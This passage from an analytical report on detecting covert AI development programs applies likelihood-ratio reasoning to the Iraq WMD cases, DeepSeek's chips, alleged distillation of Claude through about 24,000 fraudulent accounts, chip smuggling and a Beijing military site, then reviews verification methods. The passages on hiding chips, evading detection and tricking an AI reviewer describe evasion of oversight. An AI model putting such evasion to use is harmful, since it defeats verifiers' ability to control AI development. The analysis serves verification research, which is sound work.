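| No known orders for other centrifuge parts | 40% | 99% | 0.40 |
| Tests under internal pressure | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Same dimensions as Iraq's rocket tubes | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

Secrecy didn't help show whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets, because sanctions gave Iraq the same reason to hide either purchase. CIA analysts told the Senate committee's staff that Iraq used front companies even for everyday goods it could have bought legally. The Department of Energy thought the buyers' behavior was slight evidence for rockets, because they collected quotes from many suppliers and haggled over the price.

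The tubes were not unusually expensive. The October estimate treated a price of $17.50 a tube as a sign of a project of national importance, but most reports put the price at $15 or $16. An American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances.

The alloy was on international control lists because of its nuclear uses, and the estimate described it as needlessly expensive for rockets. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department told the committee's staff that this was wrong and that high-strength aluminum was the usual material for cheap rockets around the world. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had been working with centrifuge rotors made of steel and carbon fiber, which are stronger, and the Department of Energy calculated that aluminum would perform about half as well.

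The best argument that the tubes were meant for centrifuges was their tolerances, which limit how far each tube may depart from its specified shape. The Senate committee agreed that Iraq had asked for more precision than rockets usually need. But the Department of Energy found that several of the tolerances were two to five times looser than a centrifuge rotor would require, so the order was unusual for either use and looked incriminating only when analysts compared it with rockets alone.

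The engineers attributed the excess precision to inexperienced designers, who tend to specify tighter tolerances than they need when copying a foreign weapon. IAEA inspectors later traced the paperwork inside Iraq and matched each approved change in the tolerances to a new request to suppliers.

Some of the evidence still does not fit the rocket explanation well. In the months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality domestic tubes for the same rockets while it kept seeking precise ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Innocent organizations also do things that make little sense from outside. An analyst who expects otherwise will underestimate the probability of seeing such evidence from an innocent organization, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

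The estimate cited the pressure tests as a sign of centrifuges, and they do put about as much stress on a tube as spinning would. But engineers routinely pressure-test rocket bodies, because burning fuel creates high pressure inside them, whereas rotor builders normally test by spinning.

### The dimensions

The CIA told policymakers that the tubes matched a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The inner diameter was close, but the walls were more than three times as thick as Zippe's and the tubes more than twice as long. The tubes matched Iraq's rocket tubes in every dimension. A CIA chart in the October estimate compared the tubes with three centrifuge designs but not with the rocket.

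Few of the analysts who doubted that the tubes were for Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket had examined the rocket. The Ground Intelligence Center's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known its dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket, which Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

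On the table's figures, matching dimensions were 18 times as likely if the tubes were for rockets. An analyst who began at 10 to 1 in favor of centrifuges should have dropped to about 36% on learning of the match. (The alloy adds little after that, since anyone reordering the same tube would order the same alloy.)

The CIA answered that the rockets were a cover story. This deserved some weight, because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991. If the same analyst put the chance that Iraq would disguise rotors as rocket tubes at 20% instead of 5%, the analyst would end at 69%.

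But the disguise would have made the tubes harder to use in centrifuges. According to the Department of Energy, walls that thick would have tripled the weight of each rotor and the energy needed to spin it, and Iraq would have had to develop a new centrifuge almost from scratch. Machining the walls thinner would have wasted the precision Iraq had asked for. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, told investigators after the war that rockets would have been a poor cover anyway, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

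Some analysts even counted Iraq's own statements about rockets as evidence of deception. An analyst who reasons this way treats every innocent feature as equally probable whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Each likelihood ratio is then one, so nothing the suspect does can lower the analyst's suspicion. Laboratory studies have found related errors in how people weigh evidence.

### Tests of capability and other weak signs

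The CIA also paid contractors to spin the tubes. In 31 tests, one sample ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute for 65 minutes without visible damage. The Department of Energy objected that a rotor must hold that speed for years, and that the samples contractors spun until they failed broke at only slightly higher speeds. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

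Even a flawless result would have added almost nothing, because every agency already agreed, from basic engineering calculations, that well-made tubes of this alloy could serve as rotors. They disagreed about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes. Evidence that a company could build a general agent is weak for the same reason, since it doesn't show whether the company intends to build one.

The missing parts were more informative. If Iraq had planned to make 32,000 rotors, it would also have needed 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings, and the committee saw no reports that Iraq had tried to buy them. Iraq might have made these parts itself or bought them unnoticed, so the table gives the lack of reports only moderate weight.

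The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on Iraq's purchases of other items with several uses, such as magnets, and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. The joint estimate also wrongly said that many of the staff at a new magnet plant came from Iraq's old centrifuge program. They came from a different enrichment program that had used large magnets, and the Senate committee thought their experience with magnets was enough to explain why the plant employed them. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion.

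### Thirty-nine tons of food for bacteria

Growth medium is the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, and a weapons plant uses it by the ton to grow anthrax. The substance is the same in both cases, so UN inspectors looked at how much Iraq had bought. In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, they tried to tally everything Iraq had acquired against everything it had used.

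The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated April 10, reports that an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The shipment would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. In five years the hospitals would have used less than 1,000 kilograms, so about 97% of the purchase would have expired.

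Inspectors found about 22 tons of growth media still in storage and could not account for the other 17 tons, which alone would have supplied Iraq's hospitals for 85 years. Iraq offered several explanations, and the inspectors asked what else would have to be true if each were correct.

| Iraq's explanation | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Hospitals needed the media for diagnosis | The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, though it spoils soon after opening and hospitals normally get packs of 1 kilogram or less. The types that hospitals use most were missing. |
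| The order was a one-time mistake | Iraq bought more in large packages in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile the health ministry kept buying small amounts, including two types that the import agency had just bought by the ton. |
| Rioters destroyed the missing 17 tons at hospitals after the Gulf War | Iraq said that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the damaged hospitals, although tons of good media remained in storage. |
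| Documents show deliveries to the health ministry | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" them. |

A mistake was the most plausible of these explanations, since clerks sometimes add a zero. If one lawful buyer in 100 made an error this large, the likelihood ratio for the quantity alone could not exceed 100. The repeat purchases and the drums mattered because a clerical error would not explain them.

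Other purchases did not fit their stated purposes. Iraq said it had bought a spray dryer for a pesticide project, but the machine could make particles of 1 to 10 micrometers, a size suited to spreading biological agents and not to pesticides. A factory at Al Hakam that supposedly made animal feed had air filters of the kind used around infectious material. The inspectors concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the growth media to make weapons.

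Iraq confirmed the inspectors' suspicions on July 1, 1995, when it admitted to an offensive biological weapons program, according to a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October. It still denied having filled any weapons. General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. (The WMD Commission gives 157 bombs.) His defection brought out much of the detail, but the inspectors had already identified the discrepancy and Iraq had already admitted to the program.

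### Comparing purchases with lawful demand

The aluminum tubes were the harmless purchase, but they looked more alarming because they were on nuclear control lists, while growth medium is an ordinary laboratory supply. Comparing each order with measured lawful demand would have classified both correctly.

Iraq made about 10,000 Nasser rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes were about six years' supply. It had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989, and many of the remainder were corroding outdoors. The Ground Intelligence Center argued that 60,000 was too few for rockets because an army could fire that many in a week, but its analyst had no estimate of how many rockets Iraq was making. By contrast, Iraq had bought almost two centuries' supply of growth media. In both cases the amount was informative, even though the mere presence of the item was not.

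Comparing purchases with lawful use requires a reliable estimate of that use. Iraqi hospitals used so little growth medium that even a large error in the estimate would not have accounted for the country's imports. Agent developers' needs, such as Cursor's need for training tasks, can grow so fast that last year's purchases are not a reliable estimate of this year's lawful use.

A limit on what a buyer could use is safer than an estimate of its demand, because suspects can inflate the estimate. The growth media's expiry date limited how much Iraq could use, and a buyer's declared chips can similarly limit how many training tasks it could use. Iraq supplied its own hospital statistics, and a covert program could declare a more ambitious product than it meant to sell. Inspectors would need to check such claims against comparable companies.

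Unaccounted-for material also does not show when a violation took place. In 2003, about 2,160 kilograms of growth media remained unverified, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. That was still enough for more than ten years of hospital use. Yet the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had done no research on biological agents since. The gap was left over from a program that had already ended. Iraq's records were so poor that in 1999 the United Nations inspectors said they had no firm basis for either side of a biological balance sheet.

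### Two famous cases from one country

Historians and official investigators remember the tubes because the error helped to justify a war, and the growth media because the discrepancy exposed a real weapons program. Gaps that inspectors trace to clerical errors don't prompt Senate inquiries. The famous cases therefore cannot show how often lawful buyers have large unexplained gaps, which is the figure a verifier most needs. Checking ten lawful buyers and finding no such gaps would not settle the question either, because if 26% of all lawful buyers had them, a sample of ten would still contain none about one time in 20.

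An earlier case can also affect how analysts judge a later one. Iraq's success in hiding weapons programs before 1991 embarrassed the intelligence agencies, and the WMD Commission found that this made them readier to see deception in the aluminum tubes. A verifier who uncovered one covert agent program might likewise become too suspicious of the next lawful company.

Inspectors in Iraq also had unusual powers to enter factories, question engineers, demand purchasing records and weigh the growth medium left in its drums. Training tasks are harder to account for than growth medium, because a buyer can copy them to an undeclared site without reducing the number at the declared site.

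## Case reports from AI: hidden buyers, disguised customers and secret sites

The AI industry has its own cases of false identities, secret buildings and large purchases with uncertain purposes, but none has turned out to be a covert agent program. A Chinese hedge fund bought thousands of advanced chips before it announced a laboratory for general AI. American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models through false accounts. Smugglers disguised chips to get them past export controls, and an analyst suggested that a new military complex near Beijing might conceal an AI data center.

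### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng cofounded in 2015, trades on the predictions of mathematical models. Dataconomy (2025) reports that High-Flyer's first AI cluster, in 2020, had 1,100 NVIDIA A100 chips and cost 200 million yuan, and that a second cluster in 2021 had 10,000. High-Flyer could buy these chips openly because the United States had not yet restricted their export to China.

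Trading was the obvious explanation for the clusters, which WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes as supercomputers for analyzing financial data. People who knew Liang thought the chips were a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", or artificial general intelligence. A month later it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group, according to a second article in Fortune (2025). The Edge Singapore reports that DeepSeek drew on the fund's chips and research budget.

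DeepSeek was not a covert program. No rule forbade its work, and High-Flyer announced the plan before the laboratory existed. But an observer in 2021 would have faced much the same problem as a verifier.

An observer who first compared High-Flyer's computing with its declared money would have found nothing suspicious. The first cluster cost about 180,000 yuan per chip. At that rate, the second cluster's 10,000 chips would have cost 1.8 billion yuan, and probably less in such a large order. High-Flyer had raised more than 100 billion yuan from investors, so an illustrative fee of 1% a year could have paid for the second cluster in under two years.

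An outside observer would have found it harder to judge whether a trading firm needed 10,000 chips, since trading firms rarely publish such figures. If 5% of large quantitative funds would buy that many for trading alone, and 50% of funds secretly planning a general-AI laboratory would, the purchase has a likelihood ratio of 10. If one fund in 200 had such a plan, the purchase would raise the probability that the buyer had one from 0.5% to about 5%. An observer who concluded that the chips were probably for trading would have reasoned well, even though they later helped to build a general model.

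There may not have been a plan to detect in 2021. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI and had tried other fields before succeeding in finance. That suggests a long-standing interest, though founders tend to present a new venture as the natural result of their earlier work. Fortune puts more weight on regulators' pressure on quantitative traders. If Liang decided only in 2023, no evidence from 2021 could have revealed the decision.

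High-Flyer's assets also fell from about $15 billion to about $8 billion after 2021, according to WIRED. Even if the fund had bought no more chips, it would have had nearly twice as many for each dollar it managed. An analyst watching that ratio would have grown more suspicious simply because the trading business had shrunk.

Only High-Flyer's own announcement settled the question. Without it, a verifier would have had to notice other changes, such as the fund hiring language-model researchers or collecting huge amounts of text. A verifier would also need to know about large chip owners outside the AI industry, because a bank or an oil company can put the chips it already has to a new use.

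### The customers behind 24,000 accounts

Lawful developers often buy tool-use data from vendors, but they can also get it by distilling a stronger model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude without permission. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services that resell access to foreign models.

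| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence linking the traffic to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer-use agents, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
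| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordinating several tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of planned products |

These volumes are less unusual than they look. They average about 690 exchanges per account, and a coding agent may call a model tens or hundreds of times during one task. If Anthropic counts each call as an exchange, a busy programmer could pass 690 within days. At 100 calls per task attempt, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be 130,000 attempts, about half the number Together AI generated for the coding dataset it published.

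Anthropic instead distinguished the campaigns by their pattern of requests. Variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all targeted the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which is more useful for training a model than for getting work done. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

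Some of these features are common among ordinary customers. An insurer might send the same prompt thousands of times to process its claims, and many software companies switch quickly when a better model comes out. A programmer in China who only wants help with code also needs a proxy. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so signs of coordination may reveal the reseller but not which of its customers is training a model.

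The table gives rough judgments for a laboratory that is distilling a model and for an ordinary heavy user, both in China.

| Feature of the traffic | Distilling laboratory | Ordinary heavy user | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the model through a proxy | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Moves to a new model within a day | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Repeats one prompt thousands of times | 90% | 30% | 3 |
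| Asks for the reasoning behind finished answers, on a large scale | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Spreads near-identical prompts over hundreds of accounts | 70% | 1% | 70 |

The two high ratios depend on the 1% figures, which are guesses. Anthropic could measure the real rates among its own customers, but it published no false-alarm rate with its accusations.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal at this scale. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 21,600 distiller accounts and 99,800 innocent ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts would belong to a distiller. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds of flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

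### The American advisory and China's reply

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had originally accused. The US agencies accuse all six of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

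The agencies advise American providers to look for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. A lawful start-up whose engineers run coding agents all day could show all three signs. The advisory's summary does not estimate how many innocent customers they would flag. Even the accused companies were sometimes ordinary users, since the agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code to write its own internal software.

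The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why and might never complain, so the provider would have little chance to discover its mistake.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, whereas Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the exchanges it found to DeepSeek. The agencies considered more providers and a longer period, so they may have better evidence than Anthropic had. Still,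 the errors are a reason to treat the advisory's details with some caution.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Neither official addressed the false accounts or the metadata.

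The metadata is probably the best evidence, because an ordinary customer's metadata is unlikely to match the senior staff of a rival laboratory, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google also disclosed distillation attacks in February, including one on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. These reports make the general accusation more credible, though they come from companies that compete with the accused.

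Even proof of distillation would be weak evidence of a covert agent program. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the traffic revealed an unannounced project and its target skills, agentic coding and tool use. A verifier would want this kind of warning, but the project fitted MiniMax's public product plans and led to an ordinary release.

Both a covert program and a lawful agent developer could want these outputs, and neither could get them openly if the provider refused to sell to them or prohibited this use. The disguise would be better evidence of a covert program if providers sold training data from their models to any developer that identified itself. Lawful developers would then have less reason to hide, and those that still hid would be easier to investigate.

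### Relabeled chips

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a chip-smuggling case. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips. In a linked case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan.

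A false label is very strong evidence of export evasion, because lawful exporters have almost no reason to invent a manufacturer. The few innocent cases would mostly be labeling errors. If smugglers falsely label 30% of their shipments and lawful exporters one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 300.

The label provides almost no evidence of why the buyer wants the chips. Chinese buyers might want them for a chatbot, a coding assistant, scientific work, a weapons laboratory or resale to a cloud company. Export controls give all of them the same reason to hide the purchase, just as sanctions gave Iraq a reason to use front companies whether its aluminum tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. If 90% of covert agent programs and 90% of other Chinese buyers would disguise a banned shipment, the likelihood ratio is one.

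The number of chips does not help much either. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious agent program or for many smaller lawful projects. The final users might also be dozens of unrelated companies, each with a few hundred chips.

Chip smuggling and distillation may have the same cause. Anthropic argues that distilling a model on a large scale itself requires advanced chips. A developer cut off from American chips and models might therefore smuggle the chips and use false accounts to reach the models. An analyst who counted these as two independent signs of a secret agent program would overstate the evidence, because a company making an ordinary chatbot under the same restrictions might do both.

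Hidden chips would be stronger evidence of a covert program under an agreement that let lawful developers buy any chips they were willing to register. Suppose that 40% of covert programs and 1% of lawful developers then kept chips off the register. Hidden chips would be 40 times as common among covert programs. If export controls remained in place and led 20% of lawful developers in a restricted country to smuggle chips, hidden chips would be only twice as common among covert programs there. The verifier could not tell most of those programs from companies evading a trade rule.

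Prosecutors can convict someone of breaking export law without showing what the buyer planned to do with the chips. To tell whether the chips were for a covert agent program or legitimate product work, investigators would have to trace them to their final users and find out what those users were running. If officials seize a shipment at the border, the chips never reach those users, so investigators can't observe how they would have been used.

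### The military complex near Beijing

On January 30, 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. The site covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and American intelligence officials believed it would be a wartime command center. According to AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025), satellite images showed large-scale construction that had begun in mid-2024 and deep holes that military experts thought were for hardened bunkers. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* adds that about 100 cranes were at work and that the authorities had closed nearby hiking trails.

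Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed another use for the site in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. Webster argued that a headquarters would justify heavy security and provide plausible deniability for a data center. The complex has plenty of land, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. Webster also argued that one huge site is better for training than several distant ones, because chips lose time when they exchange results over long distances.

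The essay acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) had earlier suggested only that China "may be considering" such a use, and found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw a breakthrough in general AI as urgent. The idea is therefore a conjecture about where a program could hide.

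Most of the features that make the site look suspicious have ordinary military explanations. Guards turn visitors away, and signs forbid photographs and drones, as one would expect at any important military base. China also has a history of putting command posts underground. Asia Times cites a 2017 Chinese state television report that the army's existing headquarters in the hills near Beijing is 100 meters deep.

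The table compares a headquarters that hides an AI data center with one that does not. The figures are rough judgments.

| Observation | With a hidden data center | Headquarters only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, checkpoint, bans on photographs and drones | 99% | 99% | 1.0 |
| Deep underground works | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| No official mention online | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| A site of about 1,500 acres | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
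| A lake close enough for cooling | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| No public sign of large-scale computing | 70% | 99% | 0.71 |

If these observations were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 1.4. That would raise a probability of one in 200 to only about one in 143, even though almost everything about the site looks secretive.

Size has the highest ratio, but a large site could have other purposes. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a think tank in Taipei, told reporters that the construction looked more like an administrative center or a large training base than a nuclear bunker. Webster's comparison with an American data center is also misleading. The essay's figure of about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the floor area of its buildings. The land around them covers about 2,250 acres, so the Beijing site is smaller than Meta's.

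The argument for a single site is reasonable for conventional training but weaker for an agent program that relies on reinforcement learning, as Cognition's clusters on three continents show. Webster also reports that many of China's AI data centers are said to be unused. A covert program could use one of those instead of excavating a hillside that American intelligence agencies were already watching closely.

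Webster adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, which is why the lack of visible computing has a ratio of 0.71 in the table rather than a much lower one. But the same argument would apply to any large military base in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one in particular.

Better evidence could come from the electricity supply. Webster describes training runs using hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, a million chips would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Even if the chips were deep underground, the power lines and substations would have to reach the surface somewhere. A headquarters would also need backup generators and a secure supply, but that much power would be hard to explain.

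## Expert judgement: how analysts weigh indicators and what published estimates say

Nobody can count how often covert agent programs buy training tasks or hide their chips, so analysts have to estimate it. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, and their results give reason to be cautious about any likelihood ratio an expert supplies from intuition.

### How people weigh evidence

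In *Pseudodiagnosticity* (1979), Doherty, Mynatt and colleagues asked people to decide which of two islands an old pot had come from. They could look up how common each of the pot's features was on either island. They needed both figures for a feature to tell which island it made more likely, but most concentrated on one island, and the one-sided figures still shifted their opinions. An analyst who lists only what a covert program would need, without checking whether legitimate product work would need it too, makes the same mistake.

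People also mishandle facts that they know to be irrelevant. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked participants to make predictions about people, such as whether a social worker's client was likely to be a child abuser. A worrying fact about the client raised the estimates, but by less when participants also read a few irrelevant details. They seemed to average the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose a file contains one signal with a ratio of 10 and four with a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is still 10, but someone who averages the five weights (the logarithms of the ratios) will treat the file as if its ratio were about 1.6.

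Having many details about a suspect can therefore mislead analysts in either direction. Clearly irrelevant details make the one strong signal seem weaker, while alarming details that fit both explanations, such as the guards at the military complex near Beijing, may make a weak case seem stronger.

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct such errors with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the method from Heuer's chapter. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation equally well and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

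The method has done poorly in controlled trials. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts using the method were better at telling which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final probabilities than colleagues who used no particular method. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. The method again brought no advantage, and its users gave weight to evidence that did not distinguish between the explanations.

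One possible reason is that the grid discards quantities. A signal that 30% of lawful companies show and one that 0.2% show might both be marked "inconsistent with lawful work", although their likelihood ratios could differ more than a hundredfold. The experimenters in these trials also supplied the explanations, so the trials did not test whether a grid helps analysts remember an explanation they would otherwise leave out. The CIA left one out when it compared Iraq's aluminum tubes with three centrifuges but no rocket.

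### Better estimates from the same analysts

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the grid did. Analysts often give probabilities that can't all be right, such as a 30% chance that an organization is a covert program, 60% that it is a product company and 40% that it is a secretive laboratory, when it must be exactly one of the three. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

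The obvious way to correct one-sided thinking about likelihood ratios is to ask analysts separately how likely an indicator is in a covert program and how likely it is in a lawful company, and never to ask for the ratio itself. The question about lawful companies should probably come first, because it is the one analysts can check against real firms.

If analysts are equally credible, the right way to combine their estimates is to average the probabilities before calculating a ratio. Suppose three analysts agree that 30% of covert programs would hide their identity from a vendor, but estimate that 1%, 3% and 10% of lawful companies would. Their ratios are 30, 10 and 3, which average 14. Averaging the lawful figures first gives 4.7%, and a ratio of only 6.4. The second result is the right one because it uses the group's expectation of how often a lawful company would do this. Averaging the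 ratios lets the analyst with the lowest lawful figure dominate the result.

Averaging analysts' estimates cancels errors only if the analysts make different ones. Analysts who have all read about the same few Iraqi cases may share a bias, and so may members of one research team.

### How much computing a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has published a numerical model of covert AI projects. It supports AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. The model estimates how many chips China could divert before inspections began.

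A passage from the model, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval). The estimate assumes that a competent Chinese effort starts a year before the deal, that American enforcement is also competent, and that China gets the chips "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". One commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips). According to a reply, this median does not yet account for detection, so it may not measure quite the same thing as the interval.

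Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, restates the estimate more firmly, saying the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection. But an 80% interval normally leaves about a 10% chance that the true figure is above its upper end. The model's percentages are also shares of the world's computing, not China's. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's.

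The condition about unambiguous evidence limits what a verifier can learn from the model. Ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipping records, might appear in nearly every successful diversion and in many honest chip inventories. The published range doesn't measure how often it would appear in either case, so a verifier can't use the range to calculate a likelihood ratio for any signal.

In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project team puts the chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The other 90% includes some projects that would fail because they were too slow, so it is not a detection rate. The team member assumes that covert projects would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

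How much that would slow them is uncertain. In a follow-up post also titled *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing makes AI progress during an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern holds for a thirtyfold cut, progress would be about 14 times slower, with an interval of about 6 to 22. Larsen also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Averaging can help with such disagreement, and the team could make its model more useful by publishing each member's estimates.

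The model covers a state that hides chips for any purpose. It does not include agentic product companies, so it has no lawful comparison group.

### Catalogs of verification methods

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organizations, five for declared chips and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher orders each group by an informal judgment of advantages and drawbacks, including privacy, difficulty and effectiveness. For covert projects, whistleblowers come first and intelligence gathering second and third, followed by interviews and search warrants. Polygraphs and sting operations come last.

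This order does not rank methods by how well they distinguish a covert program from legitimate work, though it may be sensible for a government with a budget. A cheap method can rank high even if its alarms are often false. A sting operation, in which an undercover agent poses as a recruiter for a secret laboratory, could produce excellent evidence that a researcher was willing to break the law but almost none that a covert program existed.

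Scher gives no false-alarm rates and deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would forbid. The status of a company that trains coding agents is therefore unclear. It might count as a "high-risk organization", a term that covers organizations whose lawful work resembles restricted research.

The best method for these companies may be to have an AI system review their code and report only possible violations, which is Scher's first choice for declared organizations. Unlike a power meter, this review could show which tasks a model is trained on and whether the product waits for a person's approval. Inspectors would still need to know that they had received all the code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

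Research experiments can be small, which limits most of the other detection methods. Scher's figure of fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations studied comes from Barnett (2025) and corresponds to roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations in total. A program could develop new methods on a cluster that small and then train a model with them in a large, declared data center. Scher suggests reviewing training on declared chips for unfamiliar methods, which might catch the program at this second step. An unfamiliar method would be a strong signal if the rules had stopped most lawful research, but a very weak one in today's industry, where coding companies regularly invent training methods.

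*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical properties such as power, which can help identify workloads. The three human layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper doesn't rank the layers. It describes their advantages and disadvantages without giving error rates, and says the effectiveness of all three human layers is unclear.

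The hardware layers could eventually let a verifier establish exactly which model, data and code a company used, which power readings alone cannot do. The verifier could then test that model against the rules. For declared product companies, this would help more than any of the purchasing or hiring signals. Baker and colleagues say that the technology still needs major research, and they limit their proposal to uses of thousands of chips over several months, far more than Barnett's eight chips.

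The six layers are described as largely independent, but the human ones, such as whistleblowing and interviews, may fail together. Suppose these two methods would each miss half of all covert programs. If the misses were independent, a quarter of programs would escape both. But if the misses happen because staff are loyal, both methods may miss the same programs, and the share that escapes both could be as high as half.

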